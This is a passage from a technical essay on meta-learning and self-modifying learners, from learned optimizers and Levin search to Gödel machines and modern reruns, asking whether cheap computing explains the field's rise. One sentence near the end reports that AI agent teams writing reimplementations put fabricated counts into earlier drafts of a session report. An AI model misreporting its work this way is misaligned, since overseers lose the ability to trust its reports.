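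Meta-training on this scale makes sense only if the learned rule later saves at least as much compute. Suppose the rule in the example halves the number of training steps. Each use on a network of the same size saves 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so users would have to train 20 million such networks to recover the compute spent on meta-training. A single training run could also recover it if that run would normally take 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the rule would then have to work on a task that takes 20 million times as much compute as those in its meta-training. Whether a learned optimizer is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on meta-generalization.

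### What the 17 hours assume

Each inner step must wait for the previous one to finish, and each outer update must wait for its inner loops. The example therefore contains 100,000 × 10,000, or a billion, steps that must run in sequence. Finishing in 17 hours leaves the chip 60 microseconds per step to advance all 100 learners. If it trained the learners one at a time, it would have 0.6 microseconds for each learner's step, and each step would involve too little work to keep thousands of arithmetic units busy.

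Programmers avoid this by merging the same operation for many learners into one large operation. Metz and colleagues did so with the vectorization feature of JAX, a programming library for AI chips. The method works best when the learners have the same shape and perform the same steps at the same time, which is harder to achieve when the tasks vary as much as VeLO's did.

Memory traffic remains a cost after merging. When a laboratory trains one large network, all the training examples in a batch use the same weights, so a larger batch means more arithmetic for each weight the chip loads. In meta-training, each learner has its own weights, so adding learners increases loading and arithmetic in the same proportion. In the example, each weight takes part in 600 FLOP per step however many learners run together. Bandwidth per dollar has grown by only about 8% a year, so this part of the cost has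 fallen slowly.

If memory traffic and start-up delays increased the time per step from 60 microseconds to a millisecond, the run would take 12 days. More chips would not help much, because they could train more learners in parallel but could not shorten the sequence of steps.

### Backpropagation through the inner loop

The outer loop has to compute how a change in the rule would have changed the learner's final performance. The most direct method treats the whole inner loop as one calculation and applies the chain rule backwards, from the final error to the first step. This is backpropagation, the method used to compute gradients in ordinary training, except that it also passes through every weight update.

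*Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) describes the extra arithmetic as moderate, comparable to that of running the inner loop. The difficulty is memory, because the backward pass needs the weights, the optimizer's internal state and the network's intermediate values from every inner step. In the example, the weights alone take 0.4 megabytes per step at 32-bit precision. That is 4 gigabytes for one inner loop and 400 gigabytes for 100 learners, five times the memory of an H100.

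A program can save memory by keeping the state of only every hundredth step and recomputing the steps in between when the backward pass reaches them. It then holds about 200 steps at a time instead of 10,000, so the weights need only 8 gigabytes, but it has to run the inner loop about twice. Mixed-mode differentiation, which Kemaev and colleagues propose, also reduces memory use.

Another option is to carry the derivatives forward along with the weights, which requires no stored history. This works well for a single learning rate, where each weight needs one extra number. A learned rule with 10,000 parameters of its own, called meta-parameters, would need 10,000 extra numbers per weight, or a billion for each learner in the example. Kemaev and colleagues note that many modern applications have too many meta-parameters for this method to be practical.

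Even with unlimited memory, the result may be useless, as the network with one weight shows. After *T* steps, the derivative of its squared error with respect to the learning rate is

−4*T*(*w*₀ − *a*)²(1 − 2α)^(2*T* − 1).

With a slope of 3, a starting weight of 0 and five steps, the derivative of the final loss with respect to the learning rate α is about −24 at α = 0.1. After 100 steps, its size is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ at α = 0.1 and 2 × 10¹⁹ at α = 1.1, so the outer loop receives either almost no signal or an enormous one. In real networks, small changes to the learning rule can greatly change the course of a long training run, and Metz and colleagues report that meta-training is often extremely unstable unless something smooths out this sensitivity.

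### Truncation

Truncation avoids very long calculations by making an outer update after a short stretch of the inner loop, say 20 steps. It needs memory for only those steps, and the outer loop can make many updates during one training run. However, Kemaev and colleagues point out that the computing resources each update needs still grow in proportion to the length of the stretch. In practice, this restricts researchers to short stretches and small models.

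A short stretch favours rules that bring quick gains. To see why, add noise to the one-weight example, so that at each step the learner sees the slope plus a random error with a variance of 1. The expected squared distance *d* from the true slope then changes at each step as follows:

*d* ← (1 − 2α)²*d* + 4α²

A large learning rate α reduces the old error quickly but lets in more noise. If the outer loop evaluates the rule after one step, starting from *d* = 9, it selects α = 0.45, which brings *d* down to 0.9. Keeping that α for 100 steps leaves *d* stuck at about 0.82. The best constant α for 100 steps is near 0.02. With it, *d* is still 8.3 after one step but ends at 0.023, about 36 times lower than with α = 0.45. Researchers can start each stretch where the last one ended, so that the outer loop also covers the later stages of training, but each update still leaves out benefits that appear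 after its own stretch.

Metz and colleagues trained every model to completion for each estimate and scored only the final loss, the measure of error that training reduces, though they accepted that this was significantly less efficient. The resulting optimizers sometimes let the loss level off or rise partway through a run, which scoring after 20 steps would penalize.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies estimate the outer update without differentiating the inner loop at all. The outer loop adds a small random change to the meta-parameters θ, trains a learner with the changed rule, then trains another with the opposite change and compares the final losses:

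estimate = ε × [*L*(θ + σε) − *L*(θ − σε)] / 2σ

Here ε is a random direction, σ the size of the change and *L* the final loss. If the first learner does better, the estimate favours moving θ in its direction. The program keeps no history of the inner loop, so its memory use does not grow with the number of steps. The method estimates the slope of *L* averaged over random changes, which smooths out the erratic derivatives of long runs. VeLO used this method.

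The drawback is noise, because each pair of runs measures the slope in one random direction out of the *D* independent directions of a rule with *D* meta-parameters. For a smooth loss, the noise in an estimate from a single pair is about √*D* times as large as the gradient. With 10,000 meta-parameters and 100 pairs, one for each task in the example, the noise is still ten times as large as the gradient. The outer loop can average it out over many small updates, which is one reason it needs so many. Two runs per task also make *h* equal to 2, so the 17 hours become 33.

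Evolution strategies save memory by doing more arithmetic, and cheaper hardware has made that trade more worthwhile. Between 2007 and 2025, the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys grew about 100 times as much as the amount of memory. But averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of runs, so a 100,000-fold fall in the cost of arithmetic makes estimates only about 316 times as precise for the same money. The billion steps must also still be run in sequence.

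### Levin search

The methods described so far adjust the numbers in a rule whose form a person has chosen. A more general approach is to search through all programs in some language until one solves the task. In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a way to divide the search time among the programs. The search assigns each program a probability, which typically halves with each additional bit of length, and gives the program that fraction of the total time. If no program succeeds, the search doubles the total time and starts again.

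Suppose that the shortest solution is 20 bits long and runs for 1,000 steps. Its share of the time is 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth, so the search needs a total of about a billion steps before the solution can finish (up to four times that, counting the earlier rounds and the doubling). In general, for a solution *p* that takes *f* steps, the search takes time proportional to

*f* / *P*(*p*) = *f* × 2^(length in bits).

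*The New AI* points out that the factor 1/*P*(*p*) does not depend on problem size but may be huge. Computer scientists compare algorithms using a notation that omits constant factors, so Levin search counts as optimal even where it would never finish in practice.

Each extra bit of program length doubles the search time. If computing becomes 100,000 times cheaper, the same budget can therefore cover programs that are log₂ 100,000, or about 17, bits longer. If the search runs on ordinary processors and the gain is only 1,800-fold, the programs can be 11 bits longer. In a language with 73 instructions, each instruction takes about 6.2 bits, so 25 years of falling prices lengthen the programs within reach by two or three instructions.

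### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Schmidhuber tried to escape this exponential by reusing earlier solutions. His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), first described in 2002, works through a sequence of tasks and permanently stores the program it finds for each one. On the next task, it spends half its time on programs that continue the most recent successful one and half on fresh programs. Both kinds can copy and edit stored code. They can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow, which lets a program alter the search as it runs.

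In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber tested the method, OOPS, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of *n* disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, more than a billion for 30 disks, but a short program that calls itself can generate them all. Using a language of 71 instructions on a personal computer with a 1.5 GHz processor, OOPS could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks within a week.

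He then gave it 30 easier tasks before the Hanoi tasks. In these it had to write *n* ones followed by *n* twos, and he added two instructions for them, bringing the total to 73. It found a general solution in about 0.3 days. About three days later it found a general Hanoi program, ten instructions long, which solved every case up to 30 disks. The whole search took four days and tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs.

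The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raise the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier solution, rather than running that solution. Several of those instructions are also useful for writing a program that calls itself, so the probability of the full program rose to 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹. Without this change, the seven instructions that solve Hanoi would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and Schmidhuber estimates that the search would have taken several years. Learning the easier tasks first therefore made the solution about 2,000 times more probable (11 bits), a gain equal to about 25 years of price falls for ordinary processors.

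However, a person had to choose those tasks, because OOPS does not invent easier tasks itself. The choice of language matters even more. Schmidhuber calculates that if he had supplied only the seven instructions that the solution needs, the solution's probability would have been 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 27 million times higher than without the easier tasks. This supports Brooks's point about the human effort hidden in a learning system, at least for this experiment.

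Schmidhuber expected a billion-fold hardware speed-up, or 30 bits, over the following 30 years, enough to learn the 20-disk puzzle from scratch in about a day. At the rate that AI Impacts found for ordinary processors, the gain over 30 years would be about 8,000-fold, or 13 bits. Schmidhuber also calculated that a computer with the mass of the sun, running as fast as physics allows, might find an additional 200-bit program within a minute but would fail at 300 bits, which is about 48 instructions in his language.

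### The Gödel machine

In OOPS, programs can change the probabilities that guide the search, but the search procedure stays fixed. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) removes that restriction. A Gödel machine runs a problem solver, which interacts with the outside world, alongside a proof searcher, which looks for useful changes to any part of the software, including itself. The initial software contains axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the initial code and a utility function, usually the expected future reward.

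The proof searcher generates pairs of a rewriting program and a proof. It runs a rewrite only after proving what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

expected utility if the machine rewrites itself now > expected utility if it does not

The right-hand side includes everything the machine might gain by keeping its current code and continuing the search. A rewrite that passes is therefore the best available choice, given the axioms. The theorem also covers all the later rewrites the change makes possible, so the machine does not need a separate learner for each level of learning to learn.

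Some target theorems should be easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a theorem about a change that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to carry out. In general, searching through all proofs in order of length takes time exponential in the length of the proof. His design uses a form of Levin search over programs that write proofs, which helps when a short program can produce a long proof. The search time then grows exponentially with the length of the program, and cheaper computing again increases the length that can be searched by about 17 bits.

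According to Schmidhuber, fixed universal search methods typically have constant slowdown factors far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine could in principle remove much of this slowdown by finding a proof that justifies switching to a faster searcher. But it has to find the first such proof with its original, slow searcher, and a 100,000-fold fall in computing prices makes no practical difference against a slowdown of that size.

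Many useful changes may also have no proof. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a Gödel machine cannot make an improvement unless it can prove the improvement's value. Schmidhuber replies that humans face the same limits, but human researchers routinely adopt changes based on experiments. They might lower a learning rate because the network then recognizes more images, without proving that it would. To make the same change, a Gödel machine would need axioms about its environment strong enough to prove that the change helps, and faster chips do not provide those axioms.

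### Attempts to build one

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber wrote that practical implementations of the Gödel machine did not yet exist and would probably require a careful choice of axioms and of the initial proof searcher. In another essay that year, he attributed the impracticality of universal methods to possibly large initial overheads, and asked whether practical variants of the Gödel machine would set off runaway self-improvement by 2031.

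Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, did try to build one. Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed him about the project in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Steunebrink had written Sleight, a system in which a running program can inspect and change its own code, its variables and the list of procedures it is executing. On an average desktop computer, a program had about 50 million opportunities per second to interrupt itself and inspect or change these things. He considered this part of the problem solved.

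The remaining difficulties concerned proofs, not the price of hardware. Steunebrink was still working on a formal description of the system that a program inside it could use. Nobody yet knew how well existing theorem provers would work on proofs about running code that included the prover itself. He also named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. It implies that a consistent proof system of the usual kind cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. Before a Gödel machine can adopt a slightly different proof searcher, it has to show that the new searcher's later rewrites will be useful. The natural argument is that the new searcher will have proved them useful, but this assumes that its proofs can be trusted, which the machine cannot establish.

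More recent work has either stayed theoretical or given up the proofs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a self-improvement scheme for language models is equivalent to the Gödel machine and so has the same guarantee of optimality, but an equivalence does not make the proofs easier to find. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system compares a proposed version with the current one on fresh examples and adopts it only if there is strong enough evidence that it is better. It divides a fixed error allowance among all the tests it will ever run, so the probability of ever accepting a change that does not help stays below a chosen level, such as 5%.

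Cheap computing helps this method much more than it helps proof search. For an average improvement of μ in a score between 0 and 1, the number of comparisons that guarantees a good chance of acceptance grows as 1/μ². Wu and colleagues' formula gives about 240,000 comparisons as enough to detect a gain of one percentage point with 90% probability in the first test, at an overall error level of 5%. With 100,000 times as much computing, the same test could detect gains about 316 times smaller.

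The guarantee is much weaker than Schmidhuber's. It covers one fixed measure of performance and does not compare everything that would follow from accepting a change with everything that would follow from rejecting it. It also does not ensure that the system will find any improvement. In a demonstration on image recognition, the system tested only two changes, accepting the first and rejecting the second. The modifiable part of the system has no access to the code that runs the tests, because the statistics would be invalid if the system could rewrite that code.

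## The historical record: early experiments and their modern reruns

Well before Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003, several researchers built small systems that learned or changed their own learning rules. Most of these experiments probably ran on a single computer of the time. Later versions run on much better hardware, but nearly all also change the method, so they do not test the effect of cheaper computing on its own.

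### The 1987 thesis

Schmidhuber's diploma thesis contained two designs. One used genetic programming, in which programs mutate and compete, and applied it to itself to evolve better ways of evolving programs. The other was a set of learning mechanisms that could work on their own descriptions. To illustrate the second, he implemented a simple self-extending language and put it under pressure to become organized.

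In the abstract, which Langdon reproduces in a bibliography of genetic programming, Schmidhuber mentions a few empirical results but concedes that they show no concrete case of self-reference. He also judges the available machines clearly too weak to make self-reference likely within a reasonable time. This is better evidence for the claim about cheap computing than his later remarks, because he wrote it at the time. But he was only predicting that more computing would help, and the abstract does not estimate how much more.

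### Learned synaptic rules

In *Learning a Synaptic Learning Rule* (1990), Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier wrote a formula for changing a connection's weight and left its coefficients open. The formula used only quantities available at the connection, such as its current weight and the activity of the neurons on either side. An outer loop adjusted the coefficients until small networks trained with the formula performed well. The tasks in this line of work included simple animal conditioning and Boolean functions, which map combinations of true and false inputs to true or false.

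Tasks of this size needed very little computing. Training a ten-weight network for 1,000 steps, one example at a time, takes about 60,000 FLOP. A machine running at only a million FLOP/s could complete a million of these inner training loops in about 17 hours. The result was a learning algorithm that was itself learned, although a person had chosen its form.

### The self-referential weight matrix

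The recurrent network that Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, described in 1993 can read and change all of its own weights. Each connection has a binary address. One group of output units selects a weight to read, and a special input unit receives its value. Another group selects a weight to change, and a further output unit sets the size Δ of the change:

*w* ← *w* + Δ · *g*(distance between the address of *w* and the selected address)

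The function *g* is close to 1 when the addresses match and close to 0 otherwise. Because *g* is smooth, gradient descent can train the weights the network starts each sequence with. The network also receives its own errors as inputs, so in principle it can learn a rule that turns errors into weight changes, and then use that rule to change the rule itself.

Schmidhuber calls the paper a thought experiment and reports no experimental results. He names two disadvantages, heavy computation and many local minima, where gradient descent can get stuck. The computation is heavy because the program carries derivatives forward through the sequence. With *n* connections, it has to track how each of the *n* current weights depends on each of the *n* initial weights. Storage therefore grows as *n*², and the work per time step as *n*² log *n*.

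At 10⁸ operations per second, the round figure used above for a 1990s workstation, a network with 100 connections would need less than a millisecond per time step. One with 10,000 connections would need about 13 seconds, and its table of derivatives would fill 400 megabytes. If computing became 100,000 times cheaper, the same budget would allow about 2.5 million connections, but the table would take up 25 terabytes, the memory of more than 300 H100 chips. Memory has become cheaper much more slowly than arithmetic, so the original algorithm would still be a poor choice.

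However, the heavy computation was partly avoidable in 1993. Backpropagation through the whole sequence was already a standard method, and it needs no *n*² table, although it has to store the weights at every step. For 10,000 connections and a sequence of 100 steps, these weights take up only 4 megabytes. The work per step falls to a few million operations, or a few hundredths of a second on the same workstation, so a modest experiment was feasible. The local minima may have been the bigger obstacle, but we can't tell without a reported run.

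### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, used programs instead of networks. The learner keeps a table with the probability of each instruction at each position in its program, and draws the instructions it executes from this table. Some instructions do arithmetic or act on the environment, while others change the table. Because the table also sets how often these table-changing instructions run, the learner can change the way it changes itself. Schmidhuber designed the language around operations conventional processors do well, such as fast access to stored numbers. This made sense in 1994, but such a program gains little from a GPU.

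Most random changes to the table do harm, so the learner needs a way to remove them. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, used a rule that compares rates of reward. The program saves the old probabilities on a stack before each change and marks certain times as checkpoints. If *R*(*t*) is the total reward up to time *t*, and *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the checkpoints still on the stack, the following must hold:

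*R*(*t*)/*t* < [*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁)]/(*t* − *t*₁) < [*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₂)]/(*t* − *t*₂) < …

The average reward since each checkpoint must be higher than the average since the checkpoint before it. Otherwise the program undoes the changes made after the latest checkpoint and repeats the test.

For example, suppose a learner has collected 10 units of reward by step 1,000, 30 by step 2,000 and 45 by step 3,000, with checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. At step 3,000, its average reward per step is 0.015 since the start, 0.0175 since the first checkpoint and 0.015 since the second. The average since the second checkpoint is lower than the average since the first, so the program undoes the changes made after step 2,000. It keeps the changes made between the two checkpoints because the average since the first checkpoint is higher than the average since the start.

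The clock includes learning time and never resets between trials. A change that slows the learner at first can still survive if it leads to better changes before the next test. But the rule evaluates each change on a single history, without repeating the experiment, so a useless change can survive through luck. The rule sets no limit on the probability of such mistakes, unlike the statistical test Wu and colleagues later proposed for the same purpose.

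### What the self-modifying programs achieved

In one experiment, Schmidhuber and his colleagues gave a self-modifying learner five functions of increasing difficulty, from *x* + *y* to (*x* + *y* − *z*)⁸. The learner earned a reward whenever its answer was within 0.0001 of the correct value. After about 100 million trials, it could compute the last function almost perfectly with a program of six instructions. They estimate that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials, a billion times as many.

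A 100,000-fold fall in the price of computing would have been far too small to make random search competitive here. But self-modification does not account for the whole factor of a billion, because the experimenters also arranged the functions so that each solution helped with the next, and moved the learner on gradually as its reward improved. They did not report a run with the same sequence of functions and a fixed learning rule, which would have separated the effect of self-modification from that of the training sequence.

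Some evidence suggests that the learner changed how it learned. It soon used self-modifying instructions more often, then used them less near the end, when it had little left to learn. Of its roughly 500,000 self-modifications, only about 200 remained on the stack. Schmidhuber and colleagues say it is difficult to determine how much the learner used self-modification to improve self-modification itself.

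The best-known result comes from a simulated world of 600 by 500 pixels with two agents, two keys and two doors. One agent had to find a key and open a door for the other, which then had to find the second key and open the way to the goal. The agent that reached the goal received a reward of 5, and the other received 3. At first they reached the goal about once every 300,000 instruction cycles. Within 130,000 trials the average interval fell by a factor of 60, to 5,000 cycles, the figure Schmidhuber quotes in his talks. That figure is the mean of four simulations, each lasting about a billion cycles.

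These totals imply that most of the improvement came early. A billion cycles over 130,000 trials is an average of about 7,700 per trial, not far above the final 5,000. If trials never became much shorter than 5,000 cycles, at most about 1,200 of them can have been as long as the first ones. Several versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, could not solve the task.

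A third experiment shows more clearly how much the undo rule contributed. An agent had to find up to seven goals in a maze, sensing only whether the field ahead, left or right was free. Levin search from scratch took 39.4 million steps on the first pass through all four sets of goals. Raising the probabilities of instructions that had worked before cut the total to 980,000, a reduction by a factor of about 40. Adding the undo rule, which reversed harmful changes, cut it to 671,000, a further reduction by a factor of about 1.5.

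Those figures are for the best of 95 learning rates. Even at the best rate, a full simulation with the undo rule took 873,000 steps, so trying all 95 took at least 83 million steps, more than twice as many as searching from scratch. The undo rule did make the choice of rate less important, because the program found all the goals at every rate with the rule, but failed at many of the higher rates without it.

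### How large the early experiments were

The table gives the published size of the self-modifying systems up to 2002. It includes OOPS because Schmidhuber reported both its speed and the computer it ran on. The table uses the 61 primitive instructions from Schmidhuber's slides, but his OOPS paper gives a total of 73 for the Hanoi run.

| Year | Method | Task | Learner | Runs or steps | Hardware |
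|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Self-extending language | Organizing itself under pressure | No size in abstract | A few results | Not named in abstract, but judged too weak |
| 1993 | Self-referential weight matrix | None | *n* connections | None reported | None |
| 1997 | Adaptive Levin search with undo rule | Maze with up to seven goals | 9 instructions | 873,000 steps | Not reported |
| 1997 | Self-modifying program | Five functions | 350 probabilities, plus 7 instructions | 940 million cycles | Not reported |
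| 1997 | Two self-modifying agents | Keys and doors | Not in the 1997 paper | About 1 billion cycles, four simulations | Not reported |
| 2002 | OOPS | Towers of Hanoi | 61 primitive instructions | 345 billion instructions | 1.5 GHz personal computer |

The speed of OOPS gives a rough idea of how long the 1997 experiments took. Schmidhuber reports that its four-day Hanoi search executed about 345 billion instructions, which is about a million per second. If a 1997 computer running the self-modifying agents was ten times slower, a billion cycles would have taken just under three hours. Simulating the agents' world would have added to this, and the two programs differ, so the true figure could easily be several times higher, but the experiment probably still took hours or days. A group with one computer could have run a much longer version, so it is hard to argue that the price of computing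 alone stopped this line of research.

### An LSTM that learned to learn

In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell published *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent*, in which the outer loop trained an LSTM. For each inner loop, they chose a new function and showed the network a sequence of inputs, each accompanied by the correct answer to the previous input. The network's weights stayed fixed during the sequence, which makes this an early form of in-context learning.

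One family of tasks consisted of all quadratic functions of two variables. Such a function has six coefficients, so without further information a learner needs at least six examples to determine it exactly. According to Schmidhuber, the network's learned algorithm was faster than backpropagation. However, the network had been meta-trained on quadratic functions, while backpropagation does not assume that the function is quadratic. The comparison shows that the network had learned to exploit this narrow family of tasks, but provides no evidence of meta-generalization beyond it.

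Hochreiter and his colleagues attributed their success to gradient descent. They argued that it made larger models feasible, whereas evolutionary outer loops had restricted earlier meta-learning to models with few parameters. The LSTM was also important. Hochreiter had shown in 1991 that error signals in ordinary recurrent networks usually shrink or grow out of control as they pass back through many steps, and the LSTM largely solved this problem. Computing on ordinary processors also became perhaps 11 to 32 times cheaper between 1993 and 2001, at the rates given above. This helped, but it would not have stopped error signals from vanishing.

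### The revival of 2016

*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) returned to learned weight updates, replacing the earlier short formula with an LSTM. The LSTM had two layers of 20 units and updated every weight of the learner, keeping a separate memory for each. On the kinds of task used in meta-training, including small image classifiers, it reduced the loss faster than Adam and other hand-designed rules. It also worked on a somewhat larger network, but it failed when the researchers replaced the learner's sigmoid activation function with ReLU, another common choice.

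The basic experiment on handwritten digits was small enough that someone might have been able to run it in the late 1990s. The learner had 15,910 weights and trained for 100 steps. Running the LSTM once for every weight at every step, and then differentiating through it, takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per inner loop. A workstation running at 10⁸ FLOP/s would have needed 500 seconds per inner loop, or about two months in total if meta-training required 10,000 inner loops. Storing the LSTM's activations for stretches of 20 steps would have taken about 300 megabytes, more than most workstations had, although a program could have recomputed some of them instead of storing them.

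So one run was possible, but research rarely succeeds on the first run. A group that had to try 50 versions before one worked would have needed almost eight years on that workstation. At 10¹² FLOP/s, which a modern graphics card can easily sustain, all 50 would take about seven hours. Cheap computing may therefore have helped researchers more by allowing more attempts than by allowing a larger final experiment. Published papers usually describe only the successful run, so they understate this effect.

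*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea of the 2001 experiment to reinforcement learning. A recurrent network received its previous action and reward as inputs and kept its activations from one episode to the next. An outer loop trained it on many related tasks, including navigation in simulated mazes and slot-machine problems, in which a player must find the machine with the best payout. On the smaller slot-machine problems, the network performed nearly as well as algorithms that mathematicians had designed for them.

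On the largest slot-machine problem, the network trained by Duan and colleagues performed worse than the Gittins index, a hand-derived strategy. They then trained the same type of network to imitate that strategy, and it matched the strategy's performance. The network could therefore represent a good learning algorithm that the outer loop had failed to find. More computing might have helped the outer loop, but so might a better training method.

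Both 2016 systems were good at tasks like those in their meta-training. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, a thesis supervised by Schmidhuber, describes this as typical of meta-learning systems. Most adapt quickly within one family of tasks but work poorly on significantly different ones, whereas hand-designed rules apply almost everywhere.

### Fast weights and linear Transformers

A more direct way to test the claim about cheap computing is to run an old idea, such as fast weight programmers, on new machines. In Schmidhuber's 1991 design, a slow network learns by gradient descent to set the weights of a fast network, and these weights change with every input. In 1993 he simplified the changes to outer products, which multiply every number in one list by every number in another, so two lists of 100 numbers can change 10,000 weights at once. Schmidhuber says one of his motives was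 to have many more quickly changing variables.

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows that this design is mathematically almost the same as a linear Transformer, a cheaper variant of the standard Transformer. For each input, such a model computes a value **v** and a key **k** under which to store it:

**W** ← **W** + **v** ⊗ **k**

Here **W** is the fast weight matrix and ⊗ is the outer product. To read a value back, the model multiplies **W** by a query that resembles the key.

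The additive rule can't replace what it has stored. If it stores 3 under a key of 1, and later stores 5 under the same key, the matrix returns 8. Schlag and colleagues therefore used the delta rule, a method from around 1960 that first looks up the old value and adds only a fraction β of the difference:

**W** ← **W** + β(**v** − **Wk**) ⊗ **k**

With β = 1, the same example returns 5. The slow network learns to choose β for each input.

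"Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers" (2021) kept the slow network, the outer products and training by gradient descent from Schmidhuber's design. It changed the update rule and the way the model prepares its keys, and used a modern Transformer around the fast weights. In tests on translation and language modelling, the delta rule did better than the additive rule, though a standard Transformer of similar size remained slightly ahead in language modelling. Both update rules ran on the same kind of hardware, so the delta rule's gain came from the method. The delta rule was already about 30 years old when Schmidhuber published his outer-product design, so both main ingredients were available before computing became cheap. But almost no one could have afforded language modelling at this scale in 1993.

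### The self-referential matrix, 29 years later

In 2022 the same group applied these methods to the self-referential weight matrix. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues note that researchers had proposed such networks since the 1990s but had rarely, if ever, studied them in practice.

The new version keeps the central idea of a single matrix that processes inputs and generates its own changes. Gradient descent still trains only the initial weights. In place of binary addresses, the matrix produces a key, a query and a learning rate at each step along with its normal output, then uses the delta rule to change itself. One update can affect every weight, whereas the 1993 network could change roughly one weight per time step. The computation per step grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

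Irie and colleagues tested the matrix on few-shot learning, which means recognizing new classes of images from a handful of examples, and on reinforcement learning across several games with automatically generated levels. *Toward Self-Improving Neural Networks* (He, 2022), a trade press report, says that the matrix beat a network without memory, an LSTM, and a version of itself that could not change its own weights. The last comparison is the most informative because it suggests that self-modification itself helped. On few-shot learning, the results were only competitive with other methods.

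This is a success for the old idea but not a rerun of the old algorithm, since the update rule, tasks, hardware and software all changed at once. The published code, *modern srwm* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022), relies on custom programs for Nvidia GPUs, while Schmidhuber derived every gradient by hand in his 1993 paper. The system is also not recursively self-improving in the strict sense, because the gradient descent in its outer loop stays fixed.

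### AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a Google project, uses evolution to search for learning programs. Each candidate has three short pieces of code: one sets up the memory, one makes predictions, and one learns from each example. The search starts from empty programs. It repeatedly copies one of the better candidates, changes an instruction or an argument at random, and scores the result by how well it learns to classify small images.

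The search started from basic mathematical operations and found linear models, then two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation. It later added improvements such as normalizing gradients and averaging weights over time. It had rediscovered methods that researchers developed over several decades, although the discoveries were simple and the tasks small.

AutoML-Zero evolves programs that learn, as Schmidhuber's 1987 plan proposed, but omits the plan's self-reference. People wrote the evolutionary procedure, and the evolved programs cannot change it. The instruction set includes operations on whole vectors and matrices, so a program can express a layer of a neural network in one line. Each program's fixed division into setup, prediction and learning also narrows the search. To make the search practical, the researchers used small versions of the tasks, recognized programs that behaved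 identically and spread the work over many processors. The project shows that evolution can find learning algorithms given enough computing power and a suitable language. Whether the recursive part of the 1987 plan would work on any machine remains unknown.

### Laptop versions

The closest thing to a rerun of the success-story algorithm is cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, a simplified version from 2026. It keeps the stack and the undo rule but replaces the self-modifying program with an ordinary gradient method that adjusts 192 numbers. The agent has to reach the four corners of a five-by-five maze, one after another. All the runs together take about 1.7 seconds on a laptop.

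Over ten repetitions, the agent reached its goal in 83% of the late trials with the undo rule and 70% without it. The undo rule helped, but an agent that started from scratch for each corner did better, reaching it every time. In the 1997 mazes, where searching from scratch took a lot of computation, reusing earlier learning helped a great deal. The new version also had to wait 200 steps before testing each change. Without that delay, the fall in reward at the start of a new task made the program undo nearly everything it had learned.

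cybertronai also has a small self-referential weight matrix that trains in about five seconds on a laptop. It uses backpropagation through the sequence and the Adam optimizer, which dates from 2014, so it too differs from the original. Even if the laptop were 10,000 times faster than a 1993 workstation, the same run would have taken only 14 hours in 1993. For demonstrations of this size, knowing what to build and how to train it seems to have been the scarcer resource.

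These results deserve some caution. According to cybertronai's *Session Report* (2026), teams of AI agents wrote 58 such programs in about 41 hours, and earlier drafts of the report contained fabricated counts. The agents' speed also saved labor, which hardware prices don't include. Reimplementing dozens of old experiments would once have taken researchers months, whatever the price of a processor.

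### Why the cause remains uncertain

The early experiments and their successors show that several forms of meta-learning were feasible at a small scale on 1990s hardware. They are much weaker evidence about why the field grew only after 2016. No one appears to have run an unchanged 1990s system with 100,000 times as much computing on tasks its designers could not attempt, and nearly all the successful modern versions use better training methods as well as more computing.

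Unpublished failures make the record harder to interpret. If other groups tried self-modifying networks in the 1990s and gave up because training got stuck, the resulting gap in the literature would look the same as one caused by a lack of computing power or interest. Schmidhuber recalls that few people were interested in his group's work around 1990, and he describes the 1990s and early 2000s as a "Neural Network Winter" in which he relied on public grants to keep going. Low interest could explain the scarcity of experiments even if computers had been cheap enough.

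He also describes a case from another branch of his work where falling prices do seem to have helped. His group first tested predictability minimization, a method in which two networks compete to find patterns in data, only on toy problems. Five years later, when by his account computing had become about ten times cheaper, the group applied modified versions of the method to images, so hardware was not the only thing that had changed.

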